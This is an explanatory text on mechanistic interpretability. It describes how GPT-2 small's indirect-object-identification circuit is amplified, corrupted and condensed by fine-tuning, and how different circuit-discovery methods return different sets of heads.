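Fine-tuning is a less demanding test of a circuit than training from a new seed, because the heads already exist when the extra training starts. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI prompts for up to 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and repeated the original circuit search at several points. The last column of the table shows the difference between the new circuit's logit difference and that of the original 26 heads, both run in the fine-tuned model.

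| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Difference from the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The logit difference rose from 3.56 before fine-tuning to 26.83 after, which would make "Mary" about 450 billion times as probable as "John". The circuits matched the model more closely than the original circuit had, and every score in the table was above 98%.

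Chhabra and colleagues found that training strengthened the existing mechanism rather than creating a new one. They call this "amplification". Name mover 9.9 attended less to the subject and wrote the indirect object's name more strongly. Head 10.10, previously a backup, began to act as a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three epochs. New heads also joined the existing groups. The negative name movers, which work against the answer the model was learning to give, became stronger too.

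The researchers also copied attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original one. Each head in the original circuit then did its job better, so part of the improvement came from where the heads attended.

In the table, new heads appear to have mattered most at the beginning. They accounted for about 19% of the circuit's logit difference after one and three epochs, but less than 2% after 25 and 100. But the circuit kept growing, from 1.92% to 2.68% of the model by the paper's measure. Many of the later additions may therefore do little, or helpful and harmful additions may cancel each other out.

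In other experiments, Chhabra and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers. One dataset replaced the final name with a random name that did not occur in the prompt. After three epochs, the model still ranked "Mary" first in one example, but the logit for "Elizabeth" was only 0.30 lower. The name movers had lost most of their ability to copy the indirect object. The damage was concentrated in heads of the original circuit, and the researchers found no separate mechanism for blocking the correct answer.

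When they retrained corrupted models on correct prompts, the original mechanism returned within a few epochs. This suggests that brief harmful training changes the circuit without erasing it. It also fits Prakash and colleagues' finding that Llama-7B's circuit for tracking objects still worked in fine-tuned versions. But neither result shows that a model trained from scratch would develop the same heads, since fine-tuning starts with them in place.

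Fine-tuning designed to shrink a circuit (condensation) had a different effect on GPT-2 small, making it follow the published IOI algorithm more closely while using fewer of the published heads. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, of which 17 were among the 26 in the published circuit. It kept all three name movers and dropped three of the eight backups. Senthil Kumar then took the information that the original account assigns to the S-inhibition heads and swapped it between prompts. The answer flipped as predicted in 93% of cases, compared with 64.5% in the unmodified model. A circuit found after such training therefore does not reliably show which heads mattered before it.

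### When the method changes along with the model

Different methods find different circuits even in the same model. For IOI in GPT-2 small, four procedures gave these results:

| Procedure | Heads found | How many are in the published circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching and knockouts | 26 | 26 |
| ACDC, in one run | 9 | 9 |
| EAP-IG on the unmodified model | 61 | 25 |
| Condensation | 24 | 17 |

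The nine heads come from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which reports that they are enough to complete the task. They belong to only three classes: previous token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers. If the nine-head and 61-head circuits had come from different models, a reader could easily have concluded that the model with the 61-head circuit spreads the task over many more heads.

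In Li and Subramani's experiments, the search method affected the resulting circuit more than the task did. A comparison between models therefore needs to use the same method for each, and even then the method may suit one model better.

Scores can shift in the same way. On the prompts in the ACDC study, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 4.11 and the published circuit had 3.24. That is 79% of the full model's score, compared with the 87% that Wang and colleagues measured. The circuit would meet the Pythia study's 80% threshold on the original figures but narrowly miss it on the later ones.

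The comparison prompts can also hide differences. The GPT-2 medium and Pythia studies changed only S2, so their path patching could not have detected previous token heads such as 2.2 and 4.11, which act earlier in the sentence. Both studies also stopped at the heads that feed the inhibition heads, while Wang and colleagues found 2.2 and 4.11 one step further back. These experiments would give the same result if GPT-2 medium or Pythia marked the repeated name's first position in some other way.

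Labels can also make models look more alike than they are. A researcher who knows the original circuit will look for its seven classes and may leave a head that fits none of them unclassified. The Pythia study guards against this by including unclassified heads in the total when it calculates shares. The top-2% rule used for GPT-2 medium does not guard against it, because the rule fixes in advance how many heads each stage returns, no matter how widely the effect is spread.

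The best control is to run the new procedure on GPT-2 small too, with the same prompts, stages and thresholds. If it recovers most of the 26 heads and their connections in that model, a class missing from another model is more likely to be a real difference between the models. For the previous token heads, the missing experiment is a small one that repeats path patching into the induction heads' keys at S1+1 in GPT-2 medium and Pythia, this time with three unrelated names in the comparison prompts.
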